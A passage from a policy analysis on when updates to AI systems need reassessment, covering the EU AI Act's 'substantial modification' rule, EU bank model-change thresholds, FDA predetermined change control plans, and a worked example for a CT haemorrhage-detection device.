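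TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* that it acted diligently and that its role did not include tracking down fraud. It cites a January 2021 ruling in its favour by the appeal court in Versailles. Yeo (2015) reports in *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector* that a court in Toulon ruled against the company in 2013 and that an appeal court reversed the judgment in 2015.

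The EU has replaced the old law with its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation* describes the regulation as partly a response to cases like PIP. The European Commission has also issued guidelines on unannounced audits, though these created no new legal obligations.

PIP committed deliberate fraud, which an assessor who relies on a manufacturer's documents will struggle to detect. A software maker could do something similar, perhaps by accident, by submitting one version for assessment and installing another. An assessor could check for this by comparing the digital fingerprint of the tested version with that of the version running in hospitals, the equivalent of comparing gel purchases with sales. The check takes little effort, and the assessor could make it without notice.

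### Conditions for a reliable assessor

Third-party status guarantees few of the conditions that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat. The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent, but the provider still selects it and pays its fees. The provider may not apply to several bodies at once, but it can start with the one it expects to be most lenient. A public authority could remove that choice by assigning assessors at random for a fixed fee.

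A bank could do something similar internally by having its risk committee assign validators to models at random, keep the lending department out of decisions about validators' pay, and have a second team repeat one validation in five. If each report has a 20% chance of a repeat, a validator who files five careless reports has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that the second team will check at least one. This would make the validators more independent in practice, although applicants would still have to trust the bank's own account of the result.

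The bank's own validators have more access than outsiders, because they can examine the data, the code and the loan officers' overrides all year. The auditors in Gujarat spent about one day at each plant in each of three seasons. Outsiders can do useful work with very little access, as Facchini did in the audit of startup-funding decisions, but they have no power to keep an old model available for a repeat test. A notified body can at least demand data and more tests before it issues a certificate.

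Liability for careless assessments gives assessors a reason to look harder, but in the PIP case this incentive was slow and uncertain. PIP became insolvent, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* recounts, so patients sought compensation from the certifier. French appeal courts were still ruling on the certifier's conduct more than seven years after the first judgment. A bank that wrongly refuses applicants is usually still solvent, but most of those applicants will never learn that their scores were wrong. For credit scoring, regular checks by an authority that can demand the bank's files are likely to be more effective than lawsuits.

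A lack of technical skill was not the main problem in Gujarat, since the same firms reported more accurately when the terms of their work changed. It may be a bigger problem in assessing machine-learning models. Anisetti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certifying machine-learning applications was "more an art than a science", and no standard yet specifies how large a test of a haemorrhage detector should be. Qualified staff may also be hard to find. Many of the people who know credit scoring best already work for banks, so an authority that wanted outside assessment of credit scores would have to hire some of them and keep them from assessing their former employers' models.

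## Which changes require a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether a provider or a notified body carried out the first one. This applies even if the provider doesn't plan to sell the modified system and its current user keeps using it, so a bank can't avoid the rule by keeping its credit-scoring system in-house. Smaller changes don't require a new assessment.

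### The definition in Article 3(23)

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

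It is slightly unclear whether foreseeing a change of purpose also exempts it from a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, assumes that it does. The answer probably makes little difference in practice. If the first assessment of the head-scan device also covered chest scans, flagging collapsed lungs was already part of the assessed purpose. If it didn't, a sentence saying the maker might add chest scans could hardly replace the missing tests.

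The word "affects" is harder to interpret. It must cover more than changes that break compliance, because Article 20 already obliges providers to correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies, and such a system would fail a new assessment anyway. But it doesn't seem to cover every change that might matter. Annex VII uses the wider phrase "could affect" for changes that a provider must report to its notified body, which then decides which of them need a new assessment.

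CERRE suggests a meaning between these two, in which a change affects compliance if it alters how well the system meets the requirements and its risks change as a result. Suppose the scan device's maker set a threshold of finding 90% of haemorrhages, and a new version lowers the rate from 94% to 91%. The device still passes, but by a much smaller margin, so on this reading the change affects compliance. A rise from 94% to 97% also alters how well the device meets the requirements, and the Act doesn't specify whether improvements count.

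According to CERRE's summary of the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, a modification creates a new product only if it alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. A pure improvement would not meet that test. But updates to learned models seldom improve results for everyone. A new version that finds 97% of haemorrhages overall may find fewer of them in children than the previous version did, so the maker has to check results for such groups before calling the update an improvement.

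A provider can make a substantial modification without changing the model. For example, Article 14 requires human oversight, so a new screen that stops loan officers from overriding the score could affect compliance. CERRE also lists changes to safeguards, such as filters on a system's outputs, and to the division of responsibility between provider and user.

If a change is substantial, the modified system counts as new and needs a full conformity assessment. According to CERRE, however, the Blue Guide does not require manufacturers to repeat tests or rewrite documentation for aspects that the modification does not affect. Manufacturers can therefore reuse some of the old evidence if they can identify the unaffected aspects.

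### Systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, along with signed test reports covering the changes.

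The clearest example of a system that continues to learn is one that adjusts its own parameters as it handles new cases. A credit-scoring model that a bank updates every quarter is different, because its parameters stay fixed until the bank installs the next version. One could say that this model continues to learn four times a year, or that the bank replaces it with a new model each quarter.

If the special rule doesn't apply, the bank can still argue under the general definition that it foresaw the retraining. That definition has no standard for how precisely the bank must have foreseen it. A bank that tests every version before release should arguably need to give less detail than a provider whose system changes by itself. Still, meeting the Annex IV standard would be safer for the bank, since an authority may decide that the special rule applies.

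### Who decides whether a change is substantial

Under the full Annex VII procedure, the notified body decides whether a change requires a new conformity assessment or a supplement to the existing certificate. If a supplement is enough and the notified body approves the change, it issues the supplement. The provider must inform the notified body of any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and of any such change the provider discovers has already occurred. The provider must also report any intended change in its quality management system or in the list of AI systems it covers.

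For the scan device, Article 43(3) applies the Annex VII rules on changes to the quality management system but not point 4.7, which covers changes to the AI system itself. The maker must follow medical-device law when reporting an update, but a substantial modification still requires a new assessment. CERRE points to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. The group wrote the guidance for devices certified under the old medical-device directives, so it is only a partial guide to the AI Act.

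Annex VI contains no procedure for changes, so a bank that uses internal control must decide for itself whether a retraining is substantial. If it decides that the retraining is not substantial, the only record may be an entry in the technical documentation, where Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and disagree with the bank, but by then the bank may have been using the retrained model to decide loans for months.

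### When a customer makes the change

Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human-resources (HR) department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be substantial if the vendor did not anticipate them in its assessment. The retailer would then be responsible for assessing the modified system, even though it may never have assessed an AI system before.

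A company also becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. In CERRE's example, a company becomes a provider by building a tool for ranking CVs on top of a general-purpose language model, even though the model itself stays the same. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in HR begin using it to compare candidates.

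The original vendor is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must still help the new provider. The amended Article 25 mentions technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption can hardly help a vendor whose system was high-risk from the start. CERRE also notes that the Act does not appear to oblige the customer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not know that its responsibility for that customer's copy has ended.

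### Retraining, a lower cut-off and a new underlying model

CERRE's harder cases resemble ordinary maintenance. In one, the retailer's HR department regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Suppose the old version shortlisted 30% of qualified women and 31% of qualified men, and the new one shortlists 27% and 33%. The system's purpose hasn't changed, so the retraining is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance and the vendor did not foresee it.

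The Act neither exempts retraining on new data nor automatically treats it as a substantial modification. Because the technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for specific groups, a shift in accuracy between groups can affect compliance, but the Act doesn't specify how large the shift must be.

It also leaves open whether a plan that mentions retraining covers all the effects of that retraining. The rule for learning systems suggests that it does not, because the provider must have determined in advance the changes to both the system and its performance. "Yearly retraining on the same inputs" describes only the changes to the system. To cover performance, the plan would also need a limit, such as a maximum gap of three percentage points between men and women. The new version, with a gap of six points, would exceed that limit. The bank's credit score needs the same kind of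 limit.

In another case, the department uses the vendor's settings screen to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but more people pass, probably including more unsuitable ones. A vendor that supplies such a setting has foreseen that customers will use it, but perhaps not every value they might choose. If the vendor tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 and gave that range in the instructions, it foresaw a move from 70 to 65 but probably not a move to 40. If the vendor gave no range, the Act gives no clear answer, and the retailer can't be sure whether moving the cut-off has made it the provider.

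The vendor might instead replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. According to CERRE, the need for a new assessment then depends on whether the initial one anticipated such an update or the rule for learning systems covers it. That rule seems a poor fit, since the new model has not learned from the system's use. A vendor also cannot describe in 2027 a model that its supplier will release in 2029, though it can describe the tests that any replacement must pass. The Act leaves open whether describing those tests counts as anticipating the change. Facchini's audit suggests that they should measure the size of a bias as well as its direction.

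A change can also meet the definition of substantial modification even if the provider did not make it or know about it. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the provider may unknowingly have a substantially modified system on the market. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Advance notice of new versions is an obvious term to include.

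CERRE also considers a retailer that extends the system from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises. In CERRE's view, a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but an expansion within one listed use is ambiguous. The Act's definition of intended purpose supports treating this expansion as a change, because the definition includes the "specific context and conditions of use" and the vendor had specified entry-level retail jobs.

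Testing a new version on real people can make it unclear when the system is modified. If the bank lets the new version decide 5% of actual loan applications, it may still be testing or may already have put a modified system into use. The Act exempts development work before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits such testing of high-risk systems under safeguards that include a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The bank can reduce the uncertainty by running both versions side by side and letting the current one make every decision.

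### A chain of hospital systems

CERRE's most difficult case involves four systems from four vendors in one hospital. System A estimates a surgical patient's risk of death or a major complication within 30 days. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors the patient on the ward after the operation. It uses tight alarm thresholds for patients A rated high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to limit false alarms. System D uses C's output to help staff allocate beds. A's provider then recalibrates A on a larger, more recent group of patients, under a change plan the provider declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

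Suppose C applies its tight thresholds to patients whose risk A estimates at 10% or more, and an update to A lowers its estimate for an 80-year-old from 12% to 8%. The new estimate may well be right. But C's provider tested the looser thresholds on patients whom the old version of A had placed below 10%, and few of them were like this patient. Although C hasn't changed, it may now miss a deterioration that it would previously have caught.

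Under the Act, the update to A is unlikely to be a substantial modification, because A's provider foresaw it. C has not changed, so on a natural reading it has not been substantially modified either. The Act provides no way to determine whether the four systems together have been substantially modified, because nobody carried out an initial assessment of the combination to serve as a baseline.

Annex IV requires each provider to describe how its system interacts with other AI systems, so C's provider should at least have documented its reliance on A's estimate. CERRE also considers the duty to monitor systems after release relevant. But neither provision specifies who must retest C when A changes. The hospital is the natural candidate because it connected the systems and may be the only party that knows about every link. It could require A's vendor by contract to announce recalibrations.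 Before accepting an update, it could run the new version on recent patients and count how many would cross C's 10% boundary.

### How broadly a provider can describe future changes

Since a foreseen change is not substantial, a provider benefits from listing as many changes as it can in advance. A bank might write in its first assessment that it will retrain the score, add or remove inputs, change the form of the model and adjust the approval threshold "as conditions require". Read broadly, this would cover almost any change the bank might make to the score.

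A vendor may prefer its assessment to cover fewer of the changes that customers might make. If the assessment excludes retraining by customers, a customer who retrains the system risks becoming the provider and taking over the vendor's duties. CERRE observes that the vendor's choice of scope determines who will be responsible for reassessment before any modification is made. Customers should therefore find out what the assessment covers before they buy.

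Annex IV is the main limit on vague plans. A bank can't describe an unspecified new form of model in detail or supply test reports for it, so that part of the plan should fail. CERRE adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A broad plan also requires more evidence at the start. If the bank wants to let its approval rate vary between 50% and 80%, it should show that the score meets the requirements at both ends of that range.

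These limits work best when someone other than the provider applies them. A notified body can reject a vague plan before certification, and in the United States the FDA authorises device makers' change plans in advance. For the credit score, the bank writes the plan, judges whether it is specific enough and later decides whether each retraining falls within it.

Even a precise plan can permit a large change in small steps. If each retraining may widen the gap between two groups by one percentage point from the previous version, eight retrainings over two years can widen it by eight points without breaking the rule. CERRE proposes that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra burden. A simpler remedy is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version originally assessed.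 The Act's wording supports this, since it uses the initial assessment as the reference point.

CERRE also urges the Commission not to define substantial modification so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three could benefit from a narrow definition. The concern is still reasonable, because patients would be worse off if a maker left a known fault in its device to avoid a new assessment.

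### How EU banking rules sort model changes

EU bank supervisors have worked with more precise rules for over a decade. These rules apply to the internal ratings-based approach, which the German banks in Behn and colleagues' study used to calculate their capital requirements. The rules cover a consumer credit score only if the bank uses it for that calculation.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) divides changes into three categories. It assigns some types of change to a category by name. For the rest, a bank calculates how the change affects its risk-weighted exposures, which are its total loans, each weighted by estimated risk.

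| Fall in risk-weighted exposures | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| 1.5% or more across the whole banking group, or 15% or more in the portfolio the model covers | Obtain the supervisor's approval first |
| 5% or more in the portfolio the model covers, but below both approval thresholds | Notify the supervisor at least two months before the change |
| Any smaller fall, or a rise | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

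The bank compares the old and new versions on the same loans at the same date, so growth in lending does not distort the result. Suppose a group has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, of which one model covers €8 billion. If a new version reduces the €8 billion to €7.2 billion, exposures fall by 10% for the model's portfolio and 0.8% for the group, so the bank must give two months' notice. If the model covered €20 billion and a new version reduced that to €18.4 billion, exposures would fall by 8% for the portfolio but 1.6% for the group, and the bank would need approval.

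Only falls in risk-weighted exposures count, because the supervisor is concerned that a bank will hold too little capital. A new version that overstates the risk of self-employed borrowers would raise these exposures, so the bank could introduce it without prior notice. A similar rule to protect applicants would therefore have to count rises too.

Two of the regulation's general rules would transfer to the AI Act more easily. A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and when in doubt it must choose the category with the highest potential materiality. The AI Act's definition includes neither rule. The regulation also has a middle category of changes that the supervisor learns about in time to object. Under the AI Act's internal control, a change requires either a whole new assessment or no contact with an authority.

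The 2014 regulation is also clearer than the AI Act about extending a system to new uses. Under the version that the European Commission originally adopted, a bank generally needs approval to extend a model to another business unit or to a new type of product or borrower. A similar rule in the AI Act would have settled the case of the retailer that extends its system to all jobs.

Numerical thresholds don't stop small changes from adding up. Ten genuinely separate changes that each cut a portfolio's risk-weighted exposures by 4% would together reduce them by about a third (1 − 0.96^10), though none would reach the 5% threshold. The supervisor would at least see them in the yearly notifications.

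The rules may soon become looser. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, has drafted a revision in its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026). Under the draft, a bank would always need approval for a fundamental change to the definition of default, a fundamental redevelopment of the model or a fundamental change in how it quantifies risk. Many other changes would need only advance notice unless they crossed a numerical threshold. These include changes to the bank's validation framework, recalibration after improvements in data quality, and new inputs that do not significantly alter the ranking or distribution of borrowers.

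The draft also clarifies that a bank does not change an approved model by feeding current borrowers' details into it. Changing the data used to develop or calibrate the model does count as a change, even if the bank follows the approved method. If the bank added years of data beyond its annual addition of the latest year, it would have to give advance notice. Two months' notice is manageable for a model that the bank revises once a year, but it would take up two thirds of every cycle for a score that the bank retrains quarterly.

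The EBA explains that requests for approval had strained supervisors' resources, delayed improvements to models and left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves. Notified bodies could face the same difficulty if every routine update falls under the AI Act's definition and has to go to them. But the EBA's solution measures importance largely by capital, and a weaker validation framework might not lower the capital requirement until much later. According to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), the EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026. The draft has no legal force until the Commission endorses it, so the 2014 thresholds continue to apply.

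### The Commission's planned guidelines

The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* sets no deadline for them, but it does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a wide range of practical issues that year. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both substantial modification and responsibilities between suppliers and customers. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have been issued by early December.

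CERRE recommends combining general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications, and with numerical thresholds where feasible. It also suggests borrowing from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in much the same way. In draft guidance on that law, the Commission assessed whether example software updates enabled new kinds of attack or changed the likelihood or impact of known risks. It has since announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Working through examples would suit the AI Act too, but the existing ones concern security and can't be used to decide how far a retrained credit score may shift between groups of applicants.

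## Change plans approved in advance for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of the scan device can describe certain future updates in a predetermined change control plan when it applies to the FDA to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can install those updates later without applying again. Without a plan, it must file a new 510(k) before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which probably includes retraining it to read scans from a new type of scanner.

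### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker needs no new 510(k) for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared. A parallel rule covers high-risk devices, which need fuller approval. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as the plan intends.

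The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes a plan with the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the reissued text includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

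The guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another way of meeting the law. But if a maker departs from its authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the maker lists the changes it intends to make and the reason for each. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it suggests that the maker set limits on how far they may change and discuss the plan with the agency first.

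The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The maker states where new scans will come from, who will label them and how it will keep test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply training or tuning data. If the maker intends to use the same test data more than once, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about them.
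- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set number of new scans or a detected drift in the data. It must justify any change of architecture.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each candidate with both the original device and the latest version.
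- **Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether it has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then considers the changes together. For example, a lower alert threshold and a new scanner type might each add a tolerable number of false alarms, but both together might lead radiologists to ignore the alerts.

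The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, adopted the same structure in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026). It adds that acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

### Changes that do not qualify

A plan can cover better performance from retraining on the same kind of data, new inputs such as data from another make of scanner or the patient's age, and some improvements for a particular group of patients. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is meant for, are too hard to judge in advance.

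One of the agency's hypothetical examples closely resembles the scan device. The software flags chest X-rays on which a feeding tube looks misplaced, and its plan allows for retraining and for new X-ray machines. The maker may add machines on which the software performs equivalently. But when the maker trains the software to flag collapsed lungs as well, it needs a new submission because the plan didn't include that function, even though the new function is as accurate as the old one.

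A maker may also need a new submission if it changes the test. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

### A worked plan for a new scanner type

Suppose the FDA has cleared the scan device for two types of CT scanner, and the maker wants to add a third, type C. Sensitivity is the share of haemorrhages that the device flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a haemorrhage that it does not flag. All the numbers in this plan are illustrative.

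| Part of the plan | What the maker commits to |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the device to read head CTs from type C scanners as well; same condition, patients and role; one version for all hospitals |
| Data | Type C scans from eight hospitals, five for training and tuning and three only for testing; three radiologists label each test scan without seeing the device's output |
| Retraining | Begins once the five hospitals have supplied 2,000 scans; same architecture; the older training scans stay in |
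| Criteria for type C | On 300 scans with a haemorrhage and 600 without, the whole 95% confidence interval must be above 90% for sensitivity and above 85% for specificity |
| Criteria for the older scanners | On 300 scans with a haemorrhage, measured sensitivity no more than 2 percentage points below that of the original device or the latest version; a similar limit for specificity |
| Release | New label and release notes before installation; monthly review of missed haemorrhages by scanner type; a way to restore the previous version |

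The retrained device flags 282 of the 300 haemorrhages on type C scans, or 94%, with a confidence interval of about 91% to 96%. It leaves 528 of the 600 other scans unflagged, or 88%, with an interval of about 85.2% to 90.4%. It passes both tests, but only narrowly on specificity. It had to flag at least 281 haemorrhages to pass on sensitivity, because with 280 the interval would have started slightly below 90%.

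The maker must also test the update on the older scanners, because retraining alters parameters that the device uses for every scan. Suppose both the original device and the latest version flagged 282 of the 300 haemorrhages in that test, and the candidate flags 270. Sensitivity has fallen from 94% to 90%, twice the permitted drop, so the update fails even though it works well on the new scanners.

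In that case, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release the update. The maker may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital exporting its test scans with the wrong brightness setting. It can't raise the permitted drop to four points, because that would change the plan, and the FDA expects to review most changes to a plan in a new submission. It also can't send the candidate only to hospitals with type C scanners, because it promised one version for all hospitals. It would have had to request permission to use different versions at different hospitals in the original plan.

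If the update passes, the maker tells hospitals in a revised label, as the plan requires. The label should already state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know its performance may change. The FDA recommends that the revised label describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It also advises makers not to describe planned changes they haven't yet made, because a hospital might assume the device can already read type C scans. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether users will be able to read the new label before installation or decline the update, but it doesn't require either.

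### What the FDA's approval covers

The old device's test result serves only as a baseline, and the maker still has to test the candidate on both the new and the older scanners. The maker does reuse the FDA's judgement that this method of testing is good enough to decide whether an update of this kind is safe and effective.

One stated aim of the protocol is for the maker to generate the information it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA and keep it in its own records. The maker therefore saves the time and cost of another application, but may not avoid much testing. The FDA gives up the chance to examine the results before hospitals start using the new version.

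Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues report a real update of this kind in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). The device, Fibresolve, uses chest CTs to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

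The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the 300 patients from version 1's main study, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the confidence intervals excluded a loss of ten points, so version 2 passed.

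Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, but the maker already knew how version 1 had performed on them, which is a disadvantage if it keeps using them for later versions. The margin was also generous, since a true loss of ten points from a sensitivity of 41% would mean missing almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 found. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, so an update can satisfy its plan and leave an important weakness unchanged.

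### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

The FDA authorised 168 machine-learning devices in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had change plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Radiology devices accounted for 15 of the 28, followed by neurology with four and anaesthesiology with three. The FDA finalised its guidance late that year, so one might have expected use to grow quickly afterwards.

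More recent evidence suggests that plans are still uncommon. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examines how makers of AI devices use and report them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that most makers do not use plans and are missing an opportunity to improve their devices. They may be right, but not every device needs a plan. A maker that intends only minor changes can document them under its quality system, and one that can't yet specify its next change has nothing to put in a plan. A plan also makes the first application more complex, as the IMDRF acknowledges.

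The FDA publishes a summary of each device it authorises and recommends that it list the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Makers may leave out trade secrets. The summaries often lack other details too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, among the 168 devices from 2024, only 73 summaries gave the sex of the patients in the data and only 26 gave their race or ethnicity. If the original summary omits these details, a hospital can't tell whether an update was tested on a similar mix of patients.

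Publishing the acceptance criteria would help hospitals, even though the FDA already sees the whole plan. A hospital has to decide whether to install the update, and it can do that better if it knows what the update had to achieve. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold the criteria. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues published Fibresolve's targets, its ten-point margin and its results by type of patient, while keeping the full architecture and training procedure secret.

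### Small changes and the maker's own tests

Small permitted changes to the scan device could add up to a large one, as they could with the bank's credit score. The FDA's main safeguard is the comparison with the original device, which in the worked plan limits the total measured drop to two points. Chance errors in the tests can still allow some decline, a problem known as bio-creep. Section 515C also limits how far such changes can spread to other products, because a competitor that bases its own 510(k) on the device must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

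The safeguards depend on how well each plan is written. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that current guidance does not specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time, and proposes continuous limits on measures such as calibration and the risk of severe losses. The FDA could require every plan to include a limit on total decline in performance, though a single numerical limit for all devices would be unwise because a missed haemorrhage and a slightly inaccurate measurement do very different harm. The agency may soon have an opportunity to add this requirement. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it aims to finalise its wider guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, a draft since January 2025, in the 2027 fiscal year.

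Philosophers and lawyers have debated what *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls "the update problem": whether a regulator should authorise only the version it has examined or also allow a device that goes on changing. The most serious objection to change plans is that the FDA examines the testing method, but the maker applies it, decides whether the update has passed and benefits if it has.

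Penalties for departing from the plan give the maker a reason to be honest, and inspectors can check the records it must keep. However, the FDA has limited power to act in advance on a maker's poor track record. For a 510(k) device such as this one, the agency can refuse clearance over quality-system failings only if they are substantially likely to create a serious health risk.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated applications could delay useful improvements. This is a good argument for having plans, but it doesn't show that the maker should do all the testing itself. An independent laboratory could hold the test scans and run each candidate on them, which would add little delay once the scans were ready. A cheaper option would be to repeat a random sample of the maker's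 tests, as the engineers did with the pollution auditors' tests in Gujarat.

Independent testing becomes more important when software helps choose the update. Some developers use a language model as a "judge" to score the outputs of candidate updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selected, but acknowledges that this requirement needs testing.

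### The same device in the EU

The FDA's approval of a plan has no legal force in the EU, where the maker has to satisfy a notified body. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* explains that EU device law puts most AI diagnostic software in class IIa or IIb, the two middle risk classes. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), a core difference is that the United States leaves such rules to each sector's agency, while the EU has a general law that also covers systems that keep learning.

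The maker could describe the type C retraining in its AI Act documentation, so that it counts as a foreseen change and not a substantial modification. Device law might still require the notified body to review the update. Hellmeier and colleagues call for clearer guidance, particularly in the EU, on when fine-tuning counts as a "significant change", and suggest that makers include the fine-tuning process in the quality management system. A notified body could then examine the method before the maker uses it, much as the FDA does, but the notified body might still want to see the results for each version.

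The IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept change plans, and that these differences between countries could make it harder for makers to plan sales in several markets. The maker of the scan device might release the retrained version in Boston in March and still be waiting for its notified body's decision in June. Hospitals in Boston and Berlin would then be using different versions under the same product name, and the maker would have to record which version each test result and each report of a missed haemorrhage concerns.

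## When an earlier test result still describes the new version

The maker of the scan device can use an earlier test result for a new version if the update has not changed anything the result depends on. This applies even when the law requires a new conformity assessment, as it sometimes does. Knowing which version each result concerns may not be enough to decide which results can be used, so engineers list what each one depends on and check whether any of those things have changed.

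### Sorting evidence by what it depends on

Suppose an update changes only the device's trained parameters. The maker's evidence then divides as follows:

| What the evidence depends on | Example | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Process and staff | An audit found that the maker tests every release according to its procedure | Still holds |
| Data quality | Three radiologists labelled each test scan without seeing the device's output | Still holds for those scans |
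| Code | Alerts reach the specialist's phone within a minute | Still holds |
| Trained parameters | The device found 94 of 100 haemorrhages | Describes the old version only |
| Operating context | Radiologists opened flagged scans 20 minutes sooner | Uncertain, because the new version may send different alerts |

The fourth row covers every result about the model's behaviour. Sensitivity, for example, is

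(1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ t]

where the xᵢ are n scans with a haemorrhage, f is the model's score, θ stands for its parameters and t is the alert threshold. Each term is 1 if the device flags the scan and 0 if it does not. Since θ appears in every term, new parameters can change any of them, and the old total is no longer a measurement of the model in use. The same applies to specificity, calibration and results for particular groups of patients. The maker might argue that the two versions behave alike, but it would need a statistical comparison to support that.

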